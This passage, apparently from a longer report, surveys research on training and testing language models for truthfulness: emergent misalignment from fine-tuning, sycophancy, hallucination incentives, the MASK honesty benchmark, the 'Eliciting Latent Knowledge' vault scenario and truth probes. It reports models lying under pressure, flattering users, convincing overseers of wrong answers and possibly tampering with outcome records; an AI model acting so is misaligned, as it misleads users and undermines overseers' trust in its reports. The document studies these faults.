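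A model can also learn to behave badly from training data that contains no false statements. Betley and colleagues produced some misalignment by training on lists of numbers, which make no claims that could be false. The lists came from a model told to be evil and included numbers such as 666 and 911. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that number sequences from a misaligned model can pass on its misalignment even after researchers remove numbers with bad associations. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports similar effects from harmless facts that hint at a particular character, and even from aesthetic preferences.

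One explanation for these cases is that models learn from human writing what different kinds of people are like. Someone who knowingly presents wrong answers as true often has bad intentions, so training a model to give such answers may push it toward playing that kind of character everywhere. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives some direct support for this. It reports a pattern of activations that was already in the model before fine-tuning. Blocking the pattern during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model that had never been fine-tuned raised them to as much as 45.4%. The cause is still in dispute, but if this account is right, the model takes on a bad character because its training answers are the kind that such a character would give, whereas HAL breaks down under contradictory orders.

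The account also implies that false answers should do less damage when they have an innocent explanation. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on its own wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction saying that it answers trivia incorrectly and everything else truthfully. The model later showed no misalignment under a similar-sounding but harmless instruction. But 11.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned when the original instruction was present, so the explanation had confined the problem without removing it.

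In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code under an instruction that called it a malicious, evil assistant. When they replaced that instruction with "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", the model still gave misaligned answers, although an ordinary GPT-4.1 given the same instruction did not. Telling a model to seek the truth therefore does not reliably correct misalignment caused by training.

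If a misaligned model behaved badly only because it was dishonest, making it honest again should also make it behave well. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports an experiment close to this with Llama-3.3-70B. Training on risky financial advice raised the model's rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then used two versions of a method that shifts the model's activations in a direction associated with honest answers.

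| Model | Honesty score | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before the bad advice | 56.3% | 0% |
| After the bad advice | 46.2% | 40.7% |
| Steered toward honesty, first version | 79.4% | 24.2% |
| Steered toward honesty, second version | 74.6% | 20.8% |

Both versions of the steering made the model more honest than it was originally, but it still gave at least half as many misaligned answers as before the steering. This result comes from a single model, and shifting its activations may have changed more than its honesty, so the improvement may not be due entirely to honesty. Even if it is, about one answer in five was still misaligned in a model that scored higher for honesty than the well-behaved original.

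## What training for truth can and cannot instil

Developers can't train a model directly on the truth, so they train it to match a stand-in, such as a page of text, a rater's choice or an answer key. Whether they can make a system seek and tell the truth, as premise 5 requires, depends first on where each stand-in differs from the truth.

### Imitating what people wrote

Pretraining rewards a model as much for predicting a popular mistake as for predicting a popular truth. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which models repeated errors from their training text, including conspiracy theories. Later training removes some of these errors.

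Kalai and colleagues' main argument is that a language model would make mistakes even if every sentence in its training text were true. Researchers call a model's plausible falsehoods hallucinations. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can know only the ones it has read. Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in its training text are about people whose birthdays appear there exactly once. Alan Turing estimated that the share of items that appear once in a sample is roughly the chance that the next item will be new. So about a fifth of the birthday statements in any further text would be about people whose birthdays the model has never read. A model that imitates the text well will produce such statements about as often, with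 invented dates.

Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-calibrated model's error rate on facts like these is at least that share, minus some small corrections. With a hundred million training examples, the corrections lower that minimum from 20% to about 18%. Countries' capitals appear many times in the text, and models rarely get them wrong.

A more general theorem connects producing true statements with recognizing them. One can turn any model into a classifier by calling a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a threshold. If this classifier mislabels 10% of a set that is half valid statements and half random errors, the model will produce errors at least about 20% of the time. This assumes that the model is well calibrated and that there are far more possible errors than valid answers.

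Whether such errors are inevitable depends on what counts as an error. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarizes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can agree with the correct answer on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program would never hallucinate if it used a calculator and a database of answers and said "I don't know" to everything else. But that program would imitate human text very poorly, and pretraining rewards imitation, so a model has to learn to avoid these errors at a later stage of training.

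### Pleasing the rater

Preference training uses people's choices between pairs of answers as a stand-in for truth. Suppose a user holds a mistaken view, and 60% of raters prefer an answer that agrees with it to one that corrects it. By the usual formula, the reward model learns to score the agreeing answer about 0.4 points higher. If nothing else restrains it, training then pushes the language model to give the agreeing answer every time, even though 40% of raters preferred the correction.

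Sycophancy means shifting an answer toward what the user seems to want or believe. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites work by Sharma and colleagues as evidence that raters prefer responses that agree with them. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters also often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the reward model learns that preference too.

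Sycophancy is difficult to measure because a user's opinion can be evidence, so a model may be right to shift towards it. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) addressed this by varying who holds the opinion. They asked models for the probability of an outcome, such as how a negotiation will end or whether people in a certain country would accept an action. In one version of each question nobody gives an opinion, in another a named third party believes the outcome will happen, and in another the user believes it. If the model's answer shifts more for the user's opinion than for the third party's, they count the extra shift as sycophancy.

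| Model | Shift toward a third party's opinion (log odds) | Extra shift when the opinion is the user's | What the extra shift does to a credence of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | −0.04 | 1.16 | rises to 0.76 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | −0.08 | 0.62 | rises to 0.65 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.26 | 0.35 | rises to 0.59 |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | 0.18 | 0.20 | rises to 0.55 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | rises to 0.52 |
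| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | rises to 0.52 |

The last column assumes natural logarithms. All six models shifted further when the opinion was the user's, though the difference was slight for GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Some of the extra shift may be reasonable, since a user who asks about a negotiation may know more about it than a stranger. Where a model had reacted too little to the evidence, deferring to the user often brought it closer to the Bayesian answer by accident. The comparison can't show that preference training caused the shift, because it doesn't include the same models before and after that training.

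Atwell and colleagues also tried to train sycophancy away by fine-tuning the smallest model on 600 of its own estimates, the ones closest to what Bayes' theorem required given its other estimates. The extra shift toward users fell from 1.16 to 0.12. But the shift toward a third party's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66, so the gap narrowed largely because the model now deferred to strangers too. Whether this brought it closer to the truth depends on how reliable those opinions were, which a test of the model's self-consistency cannot measure.

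Sycophancy can also affect a model's reasoning before it answers. Tianyi Qiu's *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* describes experiments in which models did worse on two-option questions when the user supported a false answer that was easy to justify, even though the user gave no reasons. The models' written reasoning was less likely to mention opposing considerations that were harder to think of but made more sense. Qiu acknowledges that the models may have considered these without writing them down.

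### Rewarding guesses

Scoring against an answer key doesn't depend on whether a rater likes the answer, but the usual scoring rule encourages bluffing. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model that is only 10% sure of its best guess would score 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a student taking an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. Nine of the ten widely used tests they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know".

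Developers choose data, designs and training methods partly by how they affect such scores, so the incentive can shape a model even if it never trains on the tests. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, answered almost every question on one factual test and got more than three-quarters of them wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

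Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers and stating the deduction in the question. For a confidence threshold *t*, the deduction is *t*/(1 − *t*) points, so answering is worthwhile only when the model's confidence is above *t*. At *t* = 0.75, the deduction is 3 points. If the model's confidence in an answer is 0.6, its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should decline to answer. With no deduction, the expected score would be +0.6.

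| Credence in the answer | No deduction | Deduct 1 (*t* = 0.5) | Deduct 3 (*t* = 0.75) | Deduct 9 (*t* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 0.8 | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.20 | −1.00 |
| 0.95 | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.50 |

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a simple method for reducing errors on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. The model answers each question twice and declines if its answers disagree. Under ordinary marking, the method lowered every model's score (from 0.49 to 0.36 for Grok 4), so a developer who cares about accuracy rankings has a reason not to use it. When the questions stated a penalty for wrong answers, it raised every model's score.

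The models were also badly overconfident. With a stated deduction of 3 or 9 points and no second answer to check against, all four scored below zero on average, which is worse than if they had said "I don't know" every time.

These experiments changed the instructions and the marking but not the training, so they don't show how a model trained under such marking from the start would turn out. Deducting marks for wrong answers also doesn't correct confident mistakes. If the second LatGPT is 99% sure that the Earth stands still, it will answer that the Earth stands still at every threshold in the table.

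### Methods aimed at accuracy

A model's forecasts can be scored against what later happens, so the score doesn't depend on what raters believed at the time. Qiu used reinforcement learning to train a model to forecast events, with a reward based on the Brier score (the squared error of a stated probability, so lower is better). The model improved more than one that learned by imitating example answers. It became better calibrated and better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, whereas imitation made calibration worse. Eight models that Qiu compared without this training had a lot of room for improvement, with Brier scores between 0.20 and 0.27, while a human crowd scored 0.15 and always answering 50% scores 0.25. But the method works only for questions that events eventually settle.

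Training a model on correct answers can still teach it the wrong lesson about evidence. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a model recommends flights to a simulated user. The model doesn't know the user's fixed preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. In each of five rounds, it recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user wanted. The researchers trained one copy of Gemma 2, with 9 billion weights, on the user's actual choices. They trained another on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian reasoner, which were sometimes wrong because the reasoner also had to infer the preferences.

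The copy that learned from the reasoner matched the reasoner's recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the copy that learned from the true answers. The original model did little better than the 33% expected by chance. Learning from the true answers probably worked less well because the user's choice in an early round depends on preferences nobody could have inferred yet, so copying it teaches a model to guess. The reasoner's recommendation reflects what the evidence supported at that point, as a moderate answer about Copernicus would have done in 1543.

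The score gives an advantage to the copy trained on the reasoner's recommendations, because it measures agreement with that reasoner. However, probes of the two models' activations also showed that this copy's beliefs about the user's preferences were closer to the Bayesian ones. The method's main limitation is that someone must be able to calculate the ideal answer, which is possible for five rounds of choosing flights but not for most questions people ask.

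When nobody has an answer key, developers can train a model on its own labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for labels that are mutually predictable. The pretrained model estimates the probability of each statement's label from all the other labelled statements, and the score for a set of labels is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. Suppose three sums are correctly labelled, and the model predicts each label from the other two with a probability of 0.9. The score is then 3 × ln 0.9, or about −0.32. If the labels follow no pattern and every probability is 0.5, the score is about −2.08.

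Giving every statement the same label would also make the labels easy to predict, so Wen and colleagues add simple rules of logic, for example that two different answers to a question can't both be true. An algorithm searches for labels with a high score, and the model then trains on them.

The method did almost as well as training on correct labels. On TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, it scored 90.9%, against 92.0% with correct labels. An older method that relied on logical consistency alone scored 63.0%. On solutions to school mathematics problems, the new method scored 77.0%, against 78.1% with correct labels. Wen and colleagues also trained a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet the same way. On average it matched one trained on human labels, doing better at chat and safety but worse at mathematics and coding. However, the scores came from another of Anthropic's reward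 models, so they measure agreement with the company's existing standard.

The method can find only concepts that are already prominent in the pretrained model. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentions the sun, the method did no better than chance. This limitation is a serious problem where a shared falsehood is more prominent than the truth. For example, LatGPT, trained on vast amounts of church text, might label statements by whether they agree with the Church's teaching, and those labels would predict one another very well.

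Qiu tried a different approach for open questions, where the only training data may be human arguments of mixed quality. A model that imitates such arguments learns to leave out whatever they leave out. Qiu listed the considerations in each human argument and rewarded the model for the share it mentioned. If the human raises five points and the model covers four of them and adds six of its own, it scores 0.8, whatever it concludes. In Qiu's tests this produced very large improvements, including on other subjects and other measures of truth-seeking. The model learned to reason at greater length and began to write its answers as forecasts with probabilities, although the training didn't require that. It got better at thinking of considerations, but its judgment about them didn't obviously improve.

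Debate is meant to help with judgment by having two models argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. The hope is that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the judges had not read. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and model judges did so 76% of the time, compared with 48%. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. A debate about ethics has no such text to check claims against. Qiu also found that an automated judge based on debate agreed fairly well with people about hard conceptual questions, with a correlation of 0.595, but it is unclear whether that agreement would hold once a model had trained to win the judge's approval.

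*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that debate and mutual predictability share approximately the same goal of making a model's answers likely when taken together. According to its theory, such methods succeed when the pretrained model's expectations already approximate the process that generated the data well. They can therefore help a model use what it learned in pretraining, but they can't be relied on to correct a mistake present throughout it.

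### Whether gains carry over

If truth-seeking were a single skill, training it in one area should help in others. Qiu tested this after finding usable measures for six of the seven faults on his list. He trained models on one measure and tested them on the others. In about half of the tests outside the training setting, the training was useless or harmful.

Only two combinations transferred clearly. Training for consistency on conceptual questions helped models clear up conceptual confusion, and training for accuracy on forecasts made their forecasts more consistent. No training aimed at other goals made forecasts more accurate. Rewarding coverage seems to be a partial exception, but Qiu still concludes that no single training method worked reliably across the faults. Methods that sound complementary could also interfere with each other. Rewarding coverage should help a model think of considerations,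 and rewarding Brier scores should help it weigh them, yet training on one and then the other worked poorly.

Across different system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, accuracy at forecasting events was uncorrelated with accuracy at reviewing academic papers. The results for each prompt were averaged over about ten models. So instructions that improved forecasts did not tend to improve reviews. We can't tell from this whether the models that forecast best are also the best reviewers, which would be the more natural test of a general skill.

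The study's measures also call for some caution. Qiu found that the measure of consistency correlated strongly with rankings on LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. But those votes are human preferences, so they may reward sycophancy too. A measure of how much an answer helps predict independent information had no correlation with the same rankings, and Qiu counts this as a failure. A good measure of truth could fail that test because users don't vote for truth. But this measure also gave different results depending on which model made the predictions, which is better evidence that it didn't work.

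At least one of the study's evaluations used models from before mid-2024, which are very old by current standards, and Qiu describes the study as stage-setting, not conclusive. Newer models may more easily apply habits of inquiry learned in one subject to others. If they don't, a system that learned to be careful about engineering from rocket failures may be no more careful about history or ethics.

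### Truth and what the judge believes

In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit group, described a deeper problem in the report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. By learning to predict what the vault's cameras will show, it has also learned a lot about what happens there. Its developers then train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" by rewarding answers that match what people conclude from the footage.

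The AI would earn high rewards either by reporting what it knows about the vault or by working out what a person watching the footage would believe and saying that. Whenever the person is right, both policies give the same answer, so they earn the same reward.

The honest policy and the policy of matching the developers' beliefs give different answers if a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. If no such trick occurs in training, the reward gives no reason to prefer the honest policy. If tricks do occur and the developers don't notice, the reward favours matching their beliefs. For example, if the developers were fooled on 10 of 1,000 questions, the honest policy would score 990 points and the belief-matching policy would score 1,000.

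Training can already widen this gap. In a 2024 experiment by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, preference training made a model better at convincing people that its answers were right without making the answers more correct. People who had limited time to check the answers accepted wrong ones more often than they did before the training, by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems.

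One reply is that training tends to find simple solutions, and honesty looks simpler. An honest AI only has to report what it knows, while an AI that says what a human observer would believe also has to model that observer. Christiano and his co-authors were not convinced, because the AI might represent the vault in terms so unlike human ones that translating them would be harder than predicting what a person would believe. That prediction may be especially easy for language models, because they learn during pretraining to predict what people write.

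Another approach is to train only on questions that people can answer reliably and hope that the model stays honest on harder ones. Peter Hase and colleagues reported in 2024 that models trained on easy questions often did nearly as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. This is encouraging evidence that abilities carry over. But the researchers had to know the answers to the hard questions to mark them, so a model that said whatever a well-informed person would believe could have scored just as well.

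Musk's preferred solution, checking a system's answers against reality, narrows the gap considerably, because raters' opinions don't affect whether a rocket explodes or a forecast comes true. But developers learn about outcomes through records. Like the cleaning robot that points its camera at a clean patch, a system rewarded for the recorded outcome might learn to predict the record even when the record is wrong, or to change the record.

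Developers can also leave the judge's opinion out of training. Wen and colleagues tried this on a task that involved picking the man's post from a pair of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman. People got about 60% right. A model trained on its own labels, chosen to be predictable from one another, got about 80%, almost the same as when it was trained on the correct labels. If it had only reproduced what human judges believe, it should have done about as badly as they did.

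This is good evidence that researchers can draw out a model's knowledge even where it exceeds human judgment. But they could tell they had succeeded only because the bloggers had stated their own gender. The model also hadn't been rewarded in training for agreeing with those human judges, and that kind of reward is what makes the diamond case difficult. On a question that nobody can check, perfectly consistent labels might follow the truth or something else that stands out to the model, such as what people would believe.

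## What tests of truthfulness can and cannot show

Premise 5 also requires that someone can verify whether a system seeks and tells the truth. A high training score isn't enough to verify this, since a model can also get one by saying things people find believable. Researchers therefore run separate tests. They check answers against known facts, put models under pressure to lie, compare models' stated confidence with their accuracy, track how models revise their beliefs, and try to read those beliefs from activations.

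### Factual answers

The best-known early test is TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released in 2021. It has 817 questions that people often get wrong, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones, because they had learned popular misconceptions better.

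That trend later reversed. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) note in *The MASK Benchmark* that among still larger models, TruthfulQA scores rise with size. They warn against reading this as a gain in honesty, since a model that knows more facts will score higher even if it is just as willing to say something false. The questions and answers have also been public for years, so newer models may have been trained on them.

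Newer tests cover more obscure facts and often give credit for admitting ignorance. AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions and penalizes wrong answers, much as Kalai and colleagues recommend. AI CERTs, a certification company, reports a "non-hallucination" rate of about 78% for xAI's Grok 4.20. This rate is the share of questions on which a model avoided a wrong answer, usually by declining, out of those it didn't answer correctly, so it doesn't measure how many questions Grok got right.

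Suppose one model gets 20 of 100 questions right and 8 wrong, and declines 72. Its non-hallucination rate is 72/80, or 90%. Another gets 80 right and 10 wrong, and declines 10, for a rate of 50%. The first model is better at declining questions it can't answer correctly, but most people with a question would rather ask the second.

A model's correct answers can also change when it is given misleading context. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights had answered correctly in all 30 attempts, which would usually count as knowing the answers. Adding misleading context, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer, cut the model's accuracy from 100% to 33.8%. Some doubt would be reasonable, because agreement among other agents is evidence, but a model that was right 30 times out of 30 should not usually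 switch to a wrong answer.

The model's accuracy fell less under pressure on questions where it also answered related questions correctly. For each question, Xu and colleagues wrote roughly eight others on the same subject. If the question was who held a certain office, the others might cover the rest of that person's career. They then ranked the original questions by how often the model answered the related ones correctly. Under pressure from other agents, accuracy fell by 17.6 percentage points for the top 35% of questions and by 28.8 points for the bottom 35%. Factual tests would therefore reveal more if they included several related questions about each fact, but few do.

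Even a perfect score on a truthfulness test would show only that a model has the right answers to questions people have already settled. A pupil who had memorized a correct textbook would get the same score without being able to find out anything new.

### Honesty under pressure

Ren and colleagues built MASK to measure honesty separately from accuracy. It has 1,500 scenarios, each based on a checkable claim, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The researchers ask the model about the claim three times in neutral terms, and add two related questions if it is a yes-or-no claim. Consistent answers count as the model's belief. Separately, a pressure prompt gives the model a reason to say something false, for example by asking for publicity material that the truth would undermine. A second language model identifies what each reply claims, and a program compares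 the claims.

The comparison separates honesty from accuracy, as the poverty example shows.

| Neutral answer: above 5%? | Answer under pressure | Accurate belief? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | No |
| No | No | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No, although the statement is true |

The researchers tested 30 models, and none was openly honest in more than 46% of the scenarios. Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of them and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. When the researchers later asked GPT-4o, outside the original role, whether it had lied, its answers matched the benchmark's classification 83.6% of the time.

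Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate but less honest. On a scale from −1 to 1, the rank correlation with the computing power used in training was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty. This is direct evidence against the hope that capable systems will tell the truth simply because they know it.

It is weaker evidence that capability makes models lie. Ren and colleagues think the differences in honesty come largely from how developers design and fine-tune their models. The scoring may also contribute. A model's honesty score is the share of scenarios in which it doesn't lie, so evasive replies and cases where the model has no consistent belief both raise the score. Larger models have consistent beliefs more often, so they have more beliefs to contradict. In a LessWrong comment on the benchmark's announcement, *The MASK Benchmark*, a team member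 says the results were qualitatively similar under another scoring method and acknowledges that the benchmark records lies of omission as evasion.

Some models now lie much less. The top scores on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished scenarios, are about 96%. But the score counts every reply that isn't a lie, including the 25% to 35%, depending on the model, that are evasive or come from a model without a clear belief. If that share is 30%, a model that scores 96% told the truth as it saw it in 66% of the scenarios, lied in 4%, and did neither in the rest.

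xAI's reports show that such figures depend on the grading. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives a dishonesty rate of 27% on a modified version of MASK, down from 43% for Grok 4. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* gives 0.67% and the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* gives 1.90%, but both figures come from "MASK-Rectified", in which xAI no longer counts a reply as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. The change is defensible, since an actor who says he is Hamlet isn't lying. But we can't tell how much of the fall from 27% to 0.67% is due to better models and how much to more lenient grading.

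Two tests of the same fault can also give different results. In one sycophancy test on the Grok 4.20 model card, a user suggests a wrong answer to a factual question. Grok 4.20 changed its answer 4% of the time, compared with 7% for Grok 4. In the other, users with opposite opinions about, for example, whether aliens are real ask the same question. Grok 4.20's two responses differed substantially in 35% of the pairs, almost the same as Grok 4's 36%. Grok 4.5 later scored 0.01% on a test of the first kind, but had a bias rate of 20.4% on a test of whether it favoured one side of contentious issues.

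A model with a perfect MASK score could be wrong about everything, as long as it was consistent. If training had taught it a falsehood that it repeated even when asked neutrally, the benchmark would count the falsehood as its belief. The scenarios leave out subjective and widely debated questions and cover only explicit false statements. A model that recommended an investment fund with strong past returns without mentioning its high risks would not count as lying.

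### Confidence and consistency

To measure calibration, xAI used Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts. The model gives a confidence between 0% and 100% with each answer. The testers sort the answers into ten bands by confidence and compare the average confidence in each band with the share of right answers. They square the gaps, average the squares with more weight for bands with more answers, and take the square root. A perfectly calibrated model scores zero. Grok 4 scored 0.58, about the same as a model that gives 90% confidence for every answer and gets 32% right. Grok 4.20 scored 0.19.

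That is a large improvement, but a model can achieve it by lowering its confidence on every answer, without getting better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. A model could even get a perfect score by giving every answer the same confidence, like the forecaster who reports the yearly average chance of rain every day, so researchers also need to check the Brier score.

Calibration also doesn't require a model's probabilities to be consistent with each other. A model might give "the drug works" a probability of 0.7 and "the drug does not work" 0.6, even though the two must sum to 1. Someone who bet on those figures would pay $0.70 for a ticket worth $1 if the drug works and $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't, spending $1.30 to get back exactly $1 either way.

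*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested this on Jev, a TypeSafe system that answers set questions with probabilities instead of text, and on Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model. The researchers took 160 items, such as a medical research question with some evidence, each with three possible labels. For each label, they asked whether it applied and whether it did not, which gave 480 pairs of questions.

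| System and method | Average distance of the pair's sum from 1 | Pairs off by more than 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 19.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, probability stated in words | 0.122 | 11.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, probability of the next token | 0.293 | 66.5% |

Under the next-token method, Qwen gave both a statement and its negation a probability below 50% in 196 of the 480 pairs. Its score more than halved when the researchers asked it to state a probability instead, so the results depend partly on how researchers measure a model's credences. Jev was more consistent on average but still gave "yes" too much probability. Exactly one of the three labels applied, yet its probabilities for them summed to 1.14 on average instead of 1. When the researchers repeated the same questions, they found that random variation explained only about a fifth of Jev's violations. Other models may do better, and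 Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-5 followed the negation rule almost perfectly.

These checks don't need an answer key, so researchers can run them on questions nobody has settled. But a system would pass them all if it gave every label a probability of one-third and every negation two-thirds, regardless of the question, or if it was certain of the wrong label every time.

### Changes of mind

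The Martingale Score, devised by He and colleagues, tests whether a model's initial belief predicts how it will revise that belief, which it shouldn't in a good reasoner. Unlike BayesBench, it doesn't require an ideal Bayesian answer for comparison.

The researchers give a model a question and have it reason step by step. A second model, usually GPT-4o, reads the reasoning and rates how strongly each part of it supports the claim, from 0 to 1. The first rating stands for the model's starting belief and the later one for its revised belief. Over many questions, the researchers fit the straight line

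change in belief = *a* + *M* × starting belief.

The slope *M* is the Martingale Score. If *M* is 0.1 and *a* is −0.05, for example, beliefs that start at 0.9 rise to 0.94 on average, and those that start at 0.4 fall to 0.39. A positive slope means that reasoning tends to favour what the model already leaned toward, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

The tests covered six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, with three sets of instructions and three kinds of question. The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations that used step-by-step reasoning. The three exceptions were all paper reviews in which the model was instructed to stick to its first opinion.

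| Kind of question | Average slope with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|
| Forecasts of events | 0.037 |
| Decisions on whether a conference should accept a paper | 0.086 |
| Value-laden questions from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite counterarguments | 0.103 |

These slopes are per reasoning step, so the effect may build up over a long argument. It was largest on value-laden questions, where no answer key could show that a model's reasoning had led to a mistake. Instructions to think critically made little difference overall, with an average slope of 0.072, compared with 0.075 without them. Debate between two copies of a model may have helped more on forecasts, where 12 of the 18 slopes were negative and none was clearly different from zero. But it did not remove the positive slopes on the other two kinds of question.

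The score also seems to be related to accuracy, at least in forecasting, where combinations of model and instructions with slopes further from zero had worse Brier scores. At a slope of about 0.04, step-by-step forecasts were worse than answering 50% every time. He et al. did not show such a link for paper reviews, perhaps because acceptance decisions are a noisy standard.

A zero score, though, doesn't show that a model reasons well. A system that never changes its mind scores zero, because all its changes are zero. A system that tossed a coin to decide whether to raise or lower its credence by 0.1 would also score zero on average. Entrenchment on some topics can also cancel out excessive self-doubt on others.

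A positive slope can also appear without bias. Suppose a model has credences of 0.8 in one claim and 0.2 in another, but states them cautiously at first, so the judge reads them as 0.75 and 0.25. By the end, the model states them plainly. The higher one seems to rise by 0.05 and the lower one to fall by 0.05, which gives a slope of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, although the model hasn't changed its mind. Random errors by the judge have the opposite effect. If the judge reads a starting belief as too high, the belief will seem to fall afterwards, which lowers the slope. It is hard to know which effect was larger in these tests.

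The judge's ratings correlated at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two human evaluators, who checked only about 20 questions each. He and colleagues did not test what happens when a model looks up new evidence, the part of truth-seeking that would have mattered most in 1543. The models are also old by current standards.

### Reading beliefs from activations

All these tests use a model's outputs. A truth probe uses the model's activations instead, and researchers hope it can show what the model represents as true even when its output differs. A simple probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results. Researchers choose the weights so that statements labelled true get high totals and statements labelled false get low ones. Together, the weights define a "truth direction" in the network.

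Probes can find information that is missing from a model's answers. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model that said yes whenever it was asked whether a conclusion followed, so it was right exactly half the time. The paper reports that a probe trained on other kinds of argument still ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones in 96% of comparisons.

But much of that information was already in the model's output. Without a probe, the gap between its scores for "yes" and "no" ranked 88.7% of comparisons correctly. The model always scored "yes" higher, but by a wider margin when the conclusion was valid. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) found something similar in reasoning models that gave in to pressure. In one group of these cases, the probabilities just before the final answer favoured the right option 84% of the time. Developers should therefore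 compare a probe with the model's output probabilities before concluding that the model is hiding something.

More fundamentally, a probe may track something that only correlates with truth. True sentences tend to be more common, more plausible and more like what an educated person would say. In 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a method that searches for a truth direction without labels. When they added the opinion of a fictional character, Alice, to each text, the method often detected Alice's opinion instead of the truth.

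Researchers now try to rule out such alternatives. For example, a probe trained only on positive statements can fail on negated ones. *Social Priors* (2026) separated the part of the activations that depends on truth from the part that also depends on whether a sentence is negated. The resulting probe perfectly distinguished true from false statements in Qwen3-32B, whether positive or negated. The researchers then applied the same probe, without retraining it, to copies of the model fine-tuned on rival descriptions of the world. They also tested the negation of each claim, because if a copy accepts a claim, the probe should score the claim's negation as less true.

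As another control, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compared the truth direction with the direction for what people of a given era believed and found them almost at right angles. A probe might therefore show whether LatGPT represents the Earth's motion as true or only encodes the Church's denial of it. However, the paper notes that its probe may track coherence or likelihood rather than belief. To separate truth from popular opinion, researchers also need examples where they know the two differ, and they have none for mistakes that everyone still makes.

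Some statements are neither true nor false, and a model may have no information about others. A probe with only two labels must still classify all of these as true or false, so *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a third label, "neither". On some views of mathematics, that label would suit the continuum hypothesis better than "true" or "false".

A probe can also mislead researchers about when a belief formed. Suppose a model in a guessing game says it has thought of a secret object, and a researcher reads its activations after every question. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that the model may never have chosen an object, in which case the reading shows only what it currently favours. A drift from a violin to a cello would then not mean that the model had changed its mind.

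Detecting lies is harder still, because the model would have to represent lying in some consistent way. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes a hypothetical model that is a huge table of stored replies. Some of the replies could deceive people, but nothing inside the model would mark them as lies. Probes do find consistent structure in real networks, which are not lookup tables, but different kinds of deception may not all leave the same trace. Even a perfect probe would show only what the model represents as true, which could be false.

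### Limits that the tests share

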